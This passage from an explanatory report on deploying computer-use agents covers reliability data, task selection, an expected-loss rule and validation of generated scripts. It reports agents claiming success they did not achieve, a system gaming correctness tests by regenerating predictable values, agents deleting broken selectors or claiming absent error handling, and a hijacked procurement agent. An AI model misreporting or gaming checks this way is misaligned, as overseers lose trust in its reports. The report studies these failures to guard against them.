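| Clearer instructions and a plan refined twice from earlier runs | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

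Language models normally choose each word partly at random. The researchers turned off this randomness for three smaller models, with mixed results. The share of tasks solved every time rose from 12.5 to 18.0 percent for OpenCUA and from 15.2 to 20.5 percent for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2 to 16.6 percent for Qwen3-VL. When the models also followed one fixed plan in every run, the share rose to 21.9 percent for Qwen3-VL, about where it started, and to 18.8 percent for OpenCUA, but fell to 16.9 percent for UI-TARS-1.5.

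Even with a deterministic model, runs differed because the computer itself varies. *GUI-HARVEST* (2026) lists clocks, notifications, loading times and stray dialog boxes among the causes. Two runs matched for the first four steps, diverged at the fifth and ended with opposite scores. A live agent with a deterministic model is therefore less repeatable than a generated script.

The researchers made cosmetic changes to the desktop, altering the wallpaper, cursor size, icons, time zone and position of the dock (the bar that holds the application icons). The tasks stayed the same, but Sonnet 4.6 solved noticeably fewer of them every time. GPT-5's drop was smaller and could be due to chance, and Kimi's results hardly changed. This is a reason to keep a deployed agent's desktop fixed and to repeat the tests after an update that changes the desktop's appearance.

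Many of the original instructions were ambiguous. "Make Times New Roman the default Font" could apply to the open document or to all future documents, and "Add a note" to a slide could mean a comment or speaker notes. GPT-5 rewrote the instructions to include details that the scoring program checked, and the researchers corrected 25 of the 361 rewrites by hand. For a task that involved adding a researcher to a spreadsheet, the new wording specified the columns, their order and the web page to use, and success rose from 0 to 100 percent.

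With the rewritten instructions, the share of tasks that GPT-5 solved in every run rose by 12 points, the largest gain, and Sonnet 4.6's share rose by 6. Kimi succeeded in more runs overall, but the small rise in the share of tasks it solved every time could be chance. The benefit for ordinary users is uncertain because the rewrites drew on the scoring code. In one case the user wanted five addresses but a faulty check accepted only three, so the rewritten instruction asked for three. Some of the improvement therefore came from fitting the instructions to the test. An organisation can still clarify its instructions honestly by listing what a correct expense claim must contain and giving the same list to the agent and the checker.

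After a failed attempt, a simulated user told the agent what was wrong, and the agent could try again up to five times. This helped all three models, and Kimi's share of fully reliable tasks rose from 35.7 to 63.4 percent. Telling the agent only that it had failed helped less. In both cases, an automatic check had already detected the failure, and the simulated user knew what the check required. In real work, nobody would prompt the agent to try again if the failure went unnoticed. The result supports giving specific corrections when a person or program finds an error, provided the first attempt has done nothing irreversible.

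Starting from the clearer instructions, another model compared successful and failed runs and wrote advice for the next attempt. After two rounds, GPT-5 improved from 57.6 to 65.1 percent and Kimi from 38.2 to 42.4 percent, though Kimi's final gain could be due to chance. Sonnet 4.6 fell from 67.3 to 63.2 percent after the first round and recovered to 66.2 percent after the second. The researchers suspect that the advice was incomplete because Sonnet often works through code, whose effects may not appear in the screenshots. Advice that makes one agent more dependable can therefore make another less dependable, so it needs testing with the model that will use it.

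## Choosing the first tasks to automate

An agent's failures tend to cluster in particular tasks, so an organisation can avoid many of them by choosing its first tasks well. The usual advice to start with something simple is incomplete, because a simple task can still be risky. For example, changing a supplier's bank account number takes only a few clicks but can send a large payment to a thief.

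### What "simple" should mean

A good first task takes few steps, uses a stable interface and shows the agent all the information it needs, so errors are less likely. Someone can also check the result with little effort and undo the action, and an error they miss does little harm.

An agent can go wrong at any step, so the number of steps it takes matters more than the number a person would take. In *OSWorld 2.0*, agents stayed within 150 steps in only 21 percent of cases on work that takes a person less than half an hour. Logging the agent's actions over a few trial runs gives a better count than a clerk's guess.

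The information a task requires should be in the instructions or on the screens the agent will open. Agents in *OSWorld 2.0* scored lowest where they had to infer an unstated fact, keep track of many items, settle a conflict between sources or notice a change partway through the task. The conference expense claim had several of these difficulties, including an employee number that appeared only in an old claim. An easier version would supply the employee number, the policy and one receipt together.

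An agent given more information than a task requires may share too much of it. When Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) helped to test computer-use agents on applications for social assistance, the agent entered unnecessary personal details in a significant number of cases (*Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). Its recorded reasoning showed that it sometimes assumed it had to include everything it had been given.

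A stable interface does not change between the screenshot and the click, or between testing and use a month later. Anthropic suggests using Claude in trusted environments for tasks where speed is not critical, such as gathering background information or testing software. It warns that Claude may be less reliable in niche applications or when working across several applications at once, and that drop-down menus, scroll bars and complex spreadsheets can be difficult for it. The warning about niche applications is a problem for a clinic with an old record system, since such software is often the reason for wanting a computer-use agent. The clinic needs to test the agent on that system and cannot rely on results from ordinary office programs.

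A task is easy to check if the check takes much less time than the task and doesn't rely on the agent's own report. In one of OpenAI's sample programs, an agent creates a visitor badge for Mira. The program then reads the page itself and reports success only if the page shows "Badge ready: Mira". A clerk can check a drafted invoice almost as easily by comparing a few fields with the original. But checking whether a summary of a contract left out an important clause means reading the contract again.

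Whether an action can be reversed also depends on what happens outside the software. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which it can reschedule, with one that sends emails to people outside the organisation. It also points out that some changes, such as a contract or a sale, create obligations. Deleting an order from the database doesn't cancel it if the supplier has already shipped the goods.

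How much harm an error does is a separate question, because some mistakes, such as a poor summary of an internal meeting, do little harm even if nobody corrects them. An agent that can only read records can still do harm by leaking them, so IMDA counts access to sensitive data as a risk in its own right.

A task with all these properties may not need a live agent. IMDA notes that fixed, rule-based workflows serve some uses better, and a short job in a stable interface is often one of them. A live agent is more useful when the inputs vary but the job stays the same, as when 200 suppliers each use a different invoice layout and every invoice ends up in the same form.

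### Easy for a person, hard for an agent

People are poor judges of which tasks will be easy for an agent. *OSWorld 2.0* grouped its tasks by how long a skilled person would need, then compared the groups with the average partial score of five models. It counted a task as hard for agents if that average was below 0.3.

| Time a skilled person needs | Share of tasks that were hard for agents |
|---|---|
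| Less than 30 minutes | 44.4% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 57.4% |
| More than 2 hours | 76.3% |

Longer tasks were generally harder for agents, but nearly half of the quickest tasks were hard too, often because they needed quick reactions or a careful look at an image or video. Nearly a quarter of the longest tasks were not in the hard group.

The size of this mismatch is uncertain. The percentages are consistent with a group of only nine quick tasks, the benchmark's designers call their cut-offs illustrative, and at least one of the five models was much weaker than the leaders. Still, with four hard tasks out of nine, the fact that staff find a task easy is a bad reason to skip a trial.

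It also helps to watch someone do the job and note what they look at. A clerk who notices a faint "PAID" stamp on a scanned invoice may never mention it when listing the steps.

### An expected-loss rule

The properties can pull in different directions, so it is useful to put them into one calculation. An organisation should automate a task only if:

Saving per run > p × m × c + cost of checking

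As before, p is the chance that a run contains an error and c is the cost of an error that is not undone. The new term, m, is the share of errors that nobody catches in time to undo, including those noticed only after the money has gone. The cost of checking includes correcting the errors it finds. The saving is the staff time saved minus the cost of running the agent, averaged over all runs, including those that stop halfway and leave a person to finish the job.

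The table applies the rule to three tasks. All the figures are invented, and in each case the agent saves $3.50 per run before the cost of checking.

| Task | Error rate (p) | Errors missed (m) | Cost of a missed error (c) | Expected loss | Checking | Saving left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying invoice data into a draft, which a clerk compares with the invoice | 10% | 10% | $60 | $0.60 | $1.00 | $1.90 |
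| Sending a customer refund after an automatic check | 10% | 50% | $120 | $6.00 | $0.10 | −$2.60 |
| Sending a customer refund after a person approves it | 10% | 10% | $120 | $1.20 | $1.50 | $0.80 |
| Changing a supplier's bank details after a person phones the supplier | 2% | 5% | $40,000 | $40.00 | $5.00 | −$41.50 |

The invoice task is worth automating even with a mediocre agent. If checking still cost $1.00, the agent could make errors on about 40 percent of invoices before the saving disappeared. In practice the limit would be lower, because corrections would take the clerk more time. Errors at this rate are tolerable because the agent only produces a draft, which a person checks before the invoice is paid.

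The case for automating refunds is less clear. Sending them automatically loses money at a 10 percent error rate and would break even at just under 6 percent. Human approval turns the loss into a small gain, but only if the approver misses no more than about one error in six. Another option is to automate only small refunds. If a missed error cost $30 instead of $120, automatic sending would save a net $1.90 per refund.

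Changing bank details fails the test by a wide margin, even though it takes few steps and the example assumes that the agent makes far fewer errors at it. One missed error could send a $40,000 payment to the wrong account. Even if checking were free, the task would pass the test only if the agent made fewer than one missed error in about 11,400 changes. Demonstrating that rate with 95 percent confidence would take roughly 34,000 changes without a missed error, and few companies make that many.

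Fraud increases the risk in the bank example because an attacker's attempts are not random errors. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical case in which a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, then uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed the actions. An error rate from a trial on honest requests would not predict this loss.

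The rule has two weaknesses. First, it counts the agent's errors but ignores those staff would have made by hand. An organisation that knows its own error rate can add the cost of those errors to the saving. Second, m is hard to estimate because nobody has seen the missed errors. Checking a sample of accepted work again, more carefully, gives at least a rough figure.

### What organisations did in 2025

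*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) provides the best available evidence on how organisations restrict their agents. The study ran from April to November 2025 and included interviews with 20 teams using agents, 14 in full production and 6 in pilots, and a survey of people who build agents. The survey received 306 valid responses, 86 of which described a system in production or a pilot.

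Sixty respondents with such systems reported how many steps their agent runs before a person intervenes. For 68 percent it was at most 10 steps, and for 47 percent it was fewer than 5. With only 60 answers, each figure could be off by about 12 points by chance alone.

Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 used predefined workflows. One agent helps clinicians get insurance approval for treatment. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The agent decides how to carry out each stage but can't change the order. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in a sandbox with strict automatic tests.

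The people interviewed also described several properties of a good first task. Teams often released agents to their own employees first, because errors there did less harm and experts were on hand to spot them. One team gave its agent read-only access to live computer systems, where it investigated faults and wrote reports for engineers instead of making repairs. Many teams had trouble checking their agents' work. Programmers can run tests on an agent's code within minutes, but the insurance team might learn of a mistake only when a patient's approval was delayed or money was lost.

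These figures need care when applied to computer use, because the study covers language-model agents in general, many of which call databases and other services directly. One such call may retrieve a whole customer record, while a computer-use agent may need ten clicks to get through a login page and two menus. Even the short tasks in the original OSWorld took agents about 30 steps. A limit of 10 steps between human checks would therefore be far stricter for a computer-use agent than for most of the agents in the study.

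The data are more than a year old, and models have improved a great deal since. Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their own professional networks, and the teams they interviewed were mostly in the Americas. Most importantly, they chose to study successful deployments and had no comparison group of failed ones. If failed projects used short runs and fixed workflows just as often, these practices wouldn't explain why the others succeeded. The study shows that tight limits were normal among working agents in 2025, but not that the limits caused their success.

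### What governments and developers recommend

The six cybersecurity agencies take the strictest position in their joint guidance. They tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also recommend considering other options first, including dropping a low-value process altogether. Until security practices and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. By this standard, the invoice draft might qualify if the invoices contain nothing sensitive, but the bank details clearly would not.

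IMDA leaves more to the organisation's judgement. In its framework, updated in June 2026, it lists factors that affect how likely an error is and how much harm it would do, and asks each organisation to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. It warns that computer-use agents can do far more than agents with a few predefined tools, because they can take any action a person can take at the same computer. IMDA comes closer to the agencies' position on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant with weak default security, and advises against running it unmodified in critical systems, including those that handle sensitive data or financial transactions.

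In the framework's example of sorting tasks, Dayos, an automation company, scored each type of internal IT request on how bad an error would be, whether someone could reverse it, and whether human review was realistic. The agent handles about 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, though a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 percent, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent doesn't handle the last 10 percent, which include security changes. The company says the system saves $121,000 a year in licence fees, but the example includes no error rates. Some organisations would also dispute putting password resets in the safest group, since an attacker can use a reset to take over an account.

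The developers' documentation covers how to set up tasks more than which business tasks to choose. Anthropic recommends simple, well-defined tasks with explicit instructions for each step. OpenAI recommends using ordinary web search instead of a browser agent for public information that needs no interaction. For tasks that need a browser, it recommends the limits, approvals and checks described earlier. Microsoft's *Computer use* guide warns of "significant security and privacy risks" and refers customers to a separate note on choosing a use case.

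The guidance differs most in how strictly it limits sensitive work. The agencies rule it out for now. Anthropic also advises keeping Claude away from sensitive data and actions as a precaution, but allows tasks that involve sensitive user information if a person oversees them. The developers have a commercial interest in wider use, and security agencies have reason to favour caution because they deal with the attacks. None of these documents reports a trial comparing restricted deployments with less restricted ones, so their advice rests on expert judgement and known ways that agents fail.

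### The objection to starting small

A narrow pilot shows very little about how an agent will handle other work. An agent that copies invoices correctly for three months may still fail on a disputed invoice or a conference expense claim. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, solved most of OSWorld's short tasks every time but usually failed at the rest. A company that automates only short tasks also misses most of the potential saving, because a typical *OSWorld 2.0* workflow takes a person as long as about 48 typical tasks from the original OSWorld.

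Set-up costs strengthen the objection. If the invoice project cost $10,000 to build and test, a saving of $1.90 per invoice would repay it only after about 5,300 invoices. A first task therefore has to be safe and also frequent enough to repay its set-up cost.

A company can learn about hard cases without letting the agent act on them. While the agent processes simple invoices in the live system, it can attempt disputed ones in a sandbox or a shadow run. Results from simple cases should not count as evidence about hard ones, so each new kind of case needs its own trial.

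A company also gives up less than it might expect by starting with the safest tasks. Even the best agents fail more than half of long workflows, so a company that started with those workflows would have to check every result and finish or redo most of the jobs by hand. At Dayos, the safest group made up more than half of all requests. That share will differ elsewhere, but routine tasks are often a large part of an office's work.

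A company can also automate one narrow part of a valuable job. Bank of Singapore, a private bank owned by OCBC, has to document where its customers' wealth came from. According to IMDA, the bank's agents extract figures from tax and property documents, draft a memo and check it, while people verify the figures and approve the result. The agents cannot start work on their own or decide whether to accept a customer. This keeps the actions reversible and leaves the decisions to staff, but the documents are highly sensitive, so the task would not be suitable as an early use under the six agencies' advice.

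## Writing and testing automation scripts before live use

Tasks that suit a first deployment are often regular enough to script. A script repeats its faults in every similar case, so an organisation needs to find them before the script handles a live record.

### When a fixed script is safer than a live agent

A script is usually safer than a live agent when someone can write down the rules in advance, the inputs arrive in a predictable form and the interface rarely changes. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on a real job of this kind. A breast specialist in Brazil needed mammography and ultrasound reports from a laboratory's web portal, which was not connected to her patient records platform. A conventional script and a live agent each processed the same 69 patients twice, a week apart. Both had to download the right reports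 and leave everything else, including surgical letters with similar names.

| | Script | Live agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 98.90% | 96.49% |
| Reports missed | 0 of 142 | 5 of 142 |
| Wrong or duplicate downloads | 5 | 11 |
| Time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |

The agent missed all five reports in the first round. A week later it found every report for the same patients on the same portal, and the researchers could not explain the difference. However, they found why the script downloaded the wrong files. The portal showed reports in frames, which are pages inside a page, and the script sometimes chose the largest frame instead of the right one or read a frame that was still loading. After they corrected the script's rule for handling frames, the errors did not recur in later tests.

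The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small, cheap model from 2025, so a leading model from late 2026 might close the accuracy gap. The portal's layout also stayed the same throughout, which favoured the script. The study reports that both systems downloaded every expected report for all registered patients, but this seems inconsistent with the agent's five misses. The counts in the table are therefore better evidence than the success rates for each step.

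Průcha and colleagues found a similar difference in speed when they compared UiPath's conventional automation with a Claude Sonnet 4 agent on three practice exercises. When copying data from invoices, the agent took 203 seconds per run and the conventional program took 20. The conventional programs succeeded in all 30 runs across the three exercises. The agent succeeded in six of ten runs on the invoices and nine of ten when watching a share price. Its only attempt at a web form with a changing layout failed because its software froze. With so few runs, the differences in reliability could be due to chance.

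Writing the agent's instructions took 15 minutes, while building the invoice program took about four hours. A single developer built each automation once and spent about half of the four hours learning to use text-recognition software and correcting a formatting mistake, so an experienced team might see a smaller difference.

Scripts do badly when a job requires interpretation. In *Compiled AI*, Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on 5,680 invoices with poor scans and layouts from hundreds of suppliers. A script that searched for fixed text patterns extracted only 20.3 percent of the key fields correctly, while methods that used a language model reached about 80 percent.

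### Letting a model write the script

With generated scripts, a model writes the script and ordinary software runs it, which keeps much of the speed of setting up an agent. The script can still call the model for a narrow task, such as reading a field from a scanned invoice, but the model doesn't decide what happens next.

Trooskens and colleagues give the example of a program that decides whether an insurer should cover a drug. A model extracts facts from the doctor's notes, including a blood-sugar measure called A1C, and fixed code applies the insurer's rules. If the A1C is not between 3 and 20, the code sends the case to a person. This check catches impossible readings but would accept 7.9 where the notes said 9.7.

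A script that operates a screen also has to find the right button or field. The live agent in *AutoRPA* might record a click by its position, which would miss if the layout moved slightly. Chen and colleagues have a second model replace the position with a description, such as "an editable field labelled password". The code can also check that such a field exists and stop the run if it doesn't, since the failure might otherwise go unnoticed.

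Scripts built from several examples can be much more reliable than scripts built from one. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution*, turned recorded agent runs into fixed workflows for three kinds of request in imitation phone and music apps. When built from a single recording, the workflow for moving a particular alarm and turning off the others succeeded on only four of ten new cases, because its procedure included details specific to that recording, such as whether the alarm moved earlier or later. The workflow for deleting songs by release date, also built from one recording, succeeded on two of ten. With three recordings, every workflow succeeded on all ten of its new cases.

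With all the available recordings, the workflows solved 30 of 30 new cases, and the live agent solved 29. A perfect score on 30 cases is consistent with a true success rate as low as 90 percent. The new cases contained new data but no new kinds of instruction, so they did not test how the workflows would handle an unfamiliar request.

Many attempts to produce a script fail. Ming, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?*, recorded 20 attempts to turn agent runs into programs for phone, office and web tasks. To pass, each program had to repeat the three tasks it was built from. Three of the 20 passed on the first try, and 11 passed after the model repaired its code.

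The researchers then gave six of the working programs, all for phone apps, 30 new cases each. The programs succeeded in 178 of 180 runs, and live agents succeeded in 157 on the same cases. Most of the gap came from one calendar task, in which the program succeeded 30 times and the agent 14. On the other five tasks, the programs succeeded in 148 of 150 runs and the agents in 143. The comparison leaves out the nine attempts that never produced a usable program, so it shows an advantage for tested scripts, not for generated scripts in general.

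The working programs recovered their generation cost after 2 to 16 uses, not counting failed attempts or the original agent runs. García-Carrasco and colleagues counted the original runs, and their workflows took 31 to 50 uses to pay for themselves. Neither estimate includes staff time for careful testing, which could easily cost more than the model.

An organisation also has to decide what happens when a script breaks. *AutoRPA* switches to a live agent during testing, but on live records this would hand a half-finished job to an agent that nobody had tested on that job. Having the script stop and pass the case to a person would be safer. After the script is repaired, it needs the full set of tests again, because the repair may have broken something that worked before.

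### How often generated scripts are correct

The best-studied generated scripts configure servers and cloud services. Early results were poor. In *Large Language Models for IT Automation Tasks*, Hassan, Salvador and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 126 tasks based on questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. The models wrote scripts for Ansible, a tool that changes servers to match a written description. The researchers ran each script in an isolated environment and checked the result.

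The best model's first attempt succeeded 3.5 percent of the time, and its Pass@10 was 12 percent. All 14 models tested were small and open, so the results are weak evidence about the leading models of 2025 and even weaker evidence about those of late 2026. The study's analysis of 1,411 failures is still useful because it shows which kinds of error different tests need to find.

| Type of error | Share of failures |
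|---|---|
| Wrong variables, servers, file paths or templates | 44.9% |
| Wrong Ansible command or settings for it | 24.4% |
| Invalid syntax | 21.5% |
| Faulty logic or departure from the instructions | 5.8% |
| Wrong output format | 3.1% |

These shares leave out two models that failed almost entirely on syntax. For the other models, a syntax check alone would have missed nearly four in five failures. In one example, a script compared a server's version, stored as the text "7", with the number 7. The comparison was never true, so the script never set the software update's name, which a later step needed.

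Newer models do better on a related job, writing files for Terraform, a tool that creates cloud servers and networks from text files. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026) tested models on this job, and each model produced 510 files. Terraform can check whether a file is valid and produce a plan, which lists the changes Terraform would make without making them.

| Model | Valid files | Valid files that produced a plan | All files that passed both checks |
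|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 85.3% | 73.1% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 80.4% | 88.5% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 75.6% | 59.4% |

Newer models have replaced all three. Most of the planning failures were also easy to fix, since 346 of the 413 across all the tested models happened because the file needed a value that nobody had supplied. These percentages are not directly comparable with the Ansible results, because Hassan and colleagues checked whether the server ended up in the right state, whereas a file can produce a valid plan for the wrong network.

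A technically valid file may not do what the user asked for. In van den Heuvel's *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025), extra information about Terraform's settings raised overall success from 27.1 to 62.6 percent. With that information, 75.3 percent of files passed the technical checks, so about one in six valid files still failed to meet the request. *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments* (2026) reports a similar result for IaCGen, which shows a model its deployment errors and lets it try again. More files could be deployed, but far fewer matched the user's intent or met security requirements. Error messages help a model fix code that won't run, but they don't show when working code does the wrong thing.

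### When an agent says the work is finished

An agent's own report is poor evidence that its script works. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks*, Bouzenia, Cadar and Pradel (2026) gave agents 35 tasks that involved installing a software analysis tool and running it on a real project. They recorded how often each agent claimed success, then re-ran the agent's set-up and compared the output with a reference prepared by hand.

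| Agent | Model | Claimed success | Verified success |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-Agent | GPT-5-mini | 98% | 6% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | GPT-5-mini | 100% | 20% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 57% |
| ExecutionAgent | Gemini-3-Flash | 86% | 77% |
| AnalysisAgent | Gemini-3-Flash | 97% | 94% |

Some agents checked the tool's version number and then declared the job finished. Others ran the tool on a small example file instead of the project. One agent did complete the analysis but misread an old status message and never recognised that it had succeeded.

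The researchers designed AnalysisAgent to avoid these problems. Before it could stop, it had to submit evidence, such as output files, to a separate model call that could reject its claim of success. The claimed rates average three runs while the verified rates come from one, so small gaps between them mean little. All the models were also inexpensive, and leading models may overstate their success less often.

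*DeployBench* (2026) tested five leading models on getting published research software running. They completed between 7.8 and 51.0 percent of the tasks. In 102 of the 181 failures, the agent ended the run itself rather than being stopped by a time limit.

### A validation pipeline for an invoice script

A validation pipeline is a fixed series of tests that a script must pass before live use. The pipeline below combines ordinary software practice with checks from the studies above. None of those studies tested the whole series, so nobody knows how many errors it would remove in a typical office.

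Suppose a company asks a model for a script that archives paid customer invoices. Staff use the list of open invoices to remind customers who still owe money. The model writes:

```
for each invoice in open_invoices:
    if invoice.amount_paid > 0:
        copy invoice to archive
        delete invoice from open_invoices
```

The second line is wrong because it treats any payment as full payment. If a customer has paid $400 of a $1,000 invoice, the script removes the invoice from the open list and nobody asks for the other $600.

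| Stage | Input | Check | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Success conditions | The request, and a person who knows the work | Do the conditions settle which results are right? | Rules that nobody thought to write down |
| 2. Syntax and static checks | The code, without running it | Is the code valid and free of known security faults? | Valid code with the wrong rule |
| 3. Sandbox run | The code and copied or invented records | Does the script finish without an error? | Wrong results, and problems that occur only in the live system |
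| 4. State check | The sandbox records before and after the run | Does every record meet the success conditions? | Cases missing from the test data |
| 5. Bad data | Missing, duplicate and malformed records | Does the script set aside what it can't handle? | Faults that nobody imagined |
| 6. Second run | Records left by a complete or interrupted run | Does the script repeat any changes? | Repeated effects outside the sandbox, such as emails |
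| 7. Dry run | Live records, with no permission to change them | Is the list of intended changes right? | Faults in saving the changes, and records that change later |
| 8. Human reading | The code, test results and intended changes | Does someone who knows the work agree? | Anything the reader overlooks |
| 9. Way back | The sandbox after a complete run | Does the undo procedure restore the records? | Consequences outside the software |

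### From written conditions to a sandbox run

The request to archive "paid invoices" is ambiguous, so someone in the accounts department should define the term before anyone looks at the code. They might require the script to archive an invoice only when the customer has paid in full, keep all others on the open list, and leave each invoice in exactly one place with its amounts unchanged.

The conditions about what must stay the same are easy to forget. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that had to make a data store faster. It produced a version that ran about six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but did not store the data. The test values were predictable, so the program generated them again when asked. Nobody had written down that a data store must keep what users put into it, because it seemed too obvious.

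Syntax and static checks examine the code without running it. They can find a misspelled command, a missing value or a password written into the script. The invoice script would pass because `amount_paid > 0` is a valid comparison. Static security checks also miss some vulnerabilities. The one that Trooskens and colleagues tested caught 15 of 20 deliberately vulnerable pieces of code and raised no false alarms on 20 harmless workflows.

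The script then runs in a sandbox on copied or invented invoices and passes this stage too, because it finishes without an error. A sandbox run can also miss faults that depend on the live system, such as those caused by the laboratory portal's slow-loading frames. Testers can imitate some of these conditions with a mock, a stand-in that returns prepared responses. Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, recommend mocks for situations that are hard to reproduce, such as a lost connection. For the invoice script, a mock could cut the connection after the tenth invoice, but mocks imitate only the problems their authors know about.

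### Checking the result

The state check compares each record with the written conditions. Three test invoices are enough to expose the error:

| Invoice total | Amount paid | What the script does | What it should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1,000 | Archives it | Archive it |
| $1,000 | $0 | Leaves it open | Leave it open |
| $1,000 | $400 | Archives it | Leave it open |

This stage catches the mistake only if the test data include a part-paid invoice. With just the first two invoices, the script would pass even after another hundred runs, so varied test data matter more than repeated runs.

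Trooskens and colleagues measured how much comparing results with known correct answers adds to other checks. They generated code for 400 small tasks, and all of it passed the syntax and execution checks. The comparison caught 16 wrong results that would otherwise have gone into use unnoticed.

The obvious repair is to change the second line to `if invoice.amount_paid >= invoice.total`. The script then handles all three invoices correctly, but it can also archive an unpaid invoice that the original script would have left alone. This happens when the invoice has no total and the software reads the blank as zero, because the amount paid is also zero and so meets the condition.

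Tests with bad data are meant to find such faults. They should include a blank total, two invoices with the same number, and an amount written as "1.000" by a supplier or branch that uses a full stop to separate thousands. They should also include a payment entered twice, since two entries of $500 would make a half-paid $1,000 invoice look fully paid. In each case the script should leave the invoice where it is and add it to a list for a person to check. A test that only checks whether the script keeps running would pass a script that guesses.

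Next, the testers run the script again on the records the first run left. If nothing else has changed, the second run should make no changes. The invoice script passes this test after a complete run, because the archived invoices are no longer on the open list. It fails if the first run stops between the copy and the deletion, because the second run finds the invoice still open and archives a second copy.

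The script can avoid this by checking whether the archive already contains the invoice. Ansible similarly compares a server's current state with the intended one and makes only the changes still needed. In the medical study, Schulz and colleagues had both systems record each downloaded report so that later runs could skip it. Repeated actions are riskiest when they have effects outside the system, such as a second email or payment, and the sandbox should record these instead of sending them.

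### Live data, a human reader and a way back

In a dry run, the script reads live records and lists the changes it would make without making them. This reveals cases that the test data left out. Suppose nobody had tested the original script on a part-paid invoice, and its dry run listed 412 invoices. The invoice numbers alone would probably not expose the mistake. If the list also showed the amount still owed on each invoice, a total of $18,400 would expose it at once, because the total should be zero.

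For a dry run, the script should use a read-only account, because its own dry-run setting may be faulty. In a task Hassan and colleagues included that used Ansible's dry-run setting, their best model applied the setting correctly in only two of its attempts. Live records can also change after the dry run, so the script has to check each invoice again just before moving it. For example, if a customer's payment bounces overnight, an invoice on Monday's list may no longer belong there on Tuesday.

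A person then reads the code and the list of intended changes. How many mistakes people catch is a separate question, but RPA makers have published advice on where to look. UiPath's *Reviewing and validating output* warns that work from a coding agent often looks complete when part of it is missing or subtly wrong. It tells reviewers to read the actual files instead of the agent's summary, and lists several common faults:

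- A log message or a "to do" note stands in for a step that the script should perform.
- The agent has deleted a broken selector, the rule for finding a button or field, instead of repairing it.
- The summary mentions error handling, but the files contain none.
- A fix in one workflow has broken another workflow in the same project.

UiPath recommends running its automatic analyser, fixing every error and warning, and completing a local run before accepting an agent's work. If part of the work is wrong, it suggests asking the agent to regenerate that part, which it says is usually faster than correcting it by hand. It also suggests using an agent as a reviewer, giving it a specific task, such as checking one file for security problems, and telling it not to change anything.

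UiPath's guide to robotic process automation (RPA) advises treating every generated selector as a draft until someone has confirmed it in the real application. It recommends closer review of fragile selectors and of connections to a company's own systems. UiPath's *Working effectively* adds that a person should explicitly approve any action that changes a shared system, such as publishing the finished script. UiPath sells the tools, and its advice includes no figures on how many faults each check finds, but a reviewer can easily look for the faults it describes.

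The last test checks whether a run can be undone. Before the invoice script removes an invoice from the open list, it should save the original record and note which run moved it. The testers then undo a complete run in the sandbox and compare the result with the starting records. They should also enter a new payment between the run and the undo, because restoring the whole database from a backup would erase that payment, while moving back only the affected invoices would keep it. Even a perfect undo can't make up for the two months in which nobody asked a customer for $600. Permissions and undo procedures need their own safeguards during live operation.

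### Tests that share the script's misunderstanding

A company could ask the same model to write both the invoice script and its tests. If the model takes "paid" to mean "has received a payment", it may write a test in which the correct result is to archive an invoice after the customer has paid only $400 of $1,000. The script would pass, and a hundred more tests based on the same reading would not reveal the mistake.

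Krentsel and colleagues make the general argument that additional reviewers can find ordinary mistakes in code, but may all miss the same omission if they work from the same incomplete requirements. They support this with examples and reasoning, and do not measure how often a model's tests share the errors in its code.

Some evidence suggests that a model can usefully check its own work. When Bouzenia and colleagues removed the separate model call that judged AnalysisAgent's evidence, verified success fell from 89 to 69 percent. The judge ran on the same model as the agent, but it received only the evidence and an example of correct output based on the tool's official documentation. With a different model as the judge, verified success was 80 percent. Each version attempted the 35 tasks only once, and the three-task difference between the two judges could be chance.

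This check mostly addressed agents that stopped too early, which is a different problem from misreading a request. A second model could also misread "paid invoices" if it saw only those two words. The tests need to include information that the script's author did not have. For example, someone in accounts could decide the correct result for 20 varied invoices before seeing the code. Krentsel and colleagues also recommend keeping some test cases hidden during development, so that the model can't adjust its code to fit them.

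Past work provides another independent check on the script. The company can run the script on a copy of last month's open invoices and compare its choices with those the staff made at the time. Each difference needs an explanation, which may be a fault in the script, a staff mistake or an unwritten rule.

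## Limiting the damage when a run goes wrong

Testing finds some errors before live use, but the rest reach real records. An organisation can limit the damage from those errors without making the agent more accurate. In the earlier formula for expected loss, it can lower c, the cost of an error that nobody undoes, and raise u, the chance that someone can undo it.

### Which actions can be undone

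The cost of a wrong action depends largely on whether anyone can reverse it and how far its effects reach.

| | Affects one record or file | Affects many records or a shared system | Affects people outside the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Editing a draft expense claim | Relabelling invoices in software that keeps old versions | Proposing a meeting time |
| Possible to undo, at a cost | Overwriting a file that last night's backup contains | Archiving hundreds of unpaid invoices | Paying a supplier twice |
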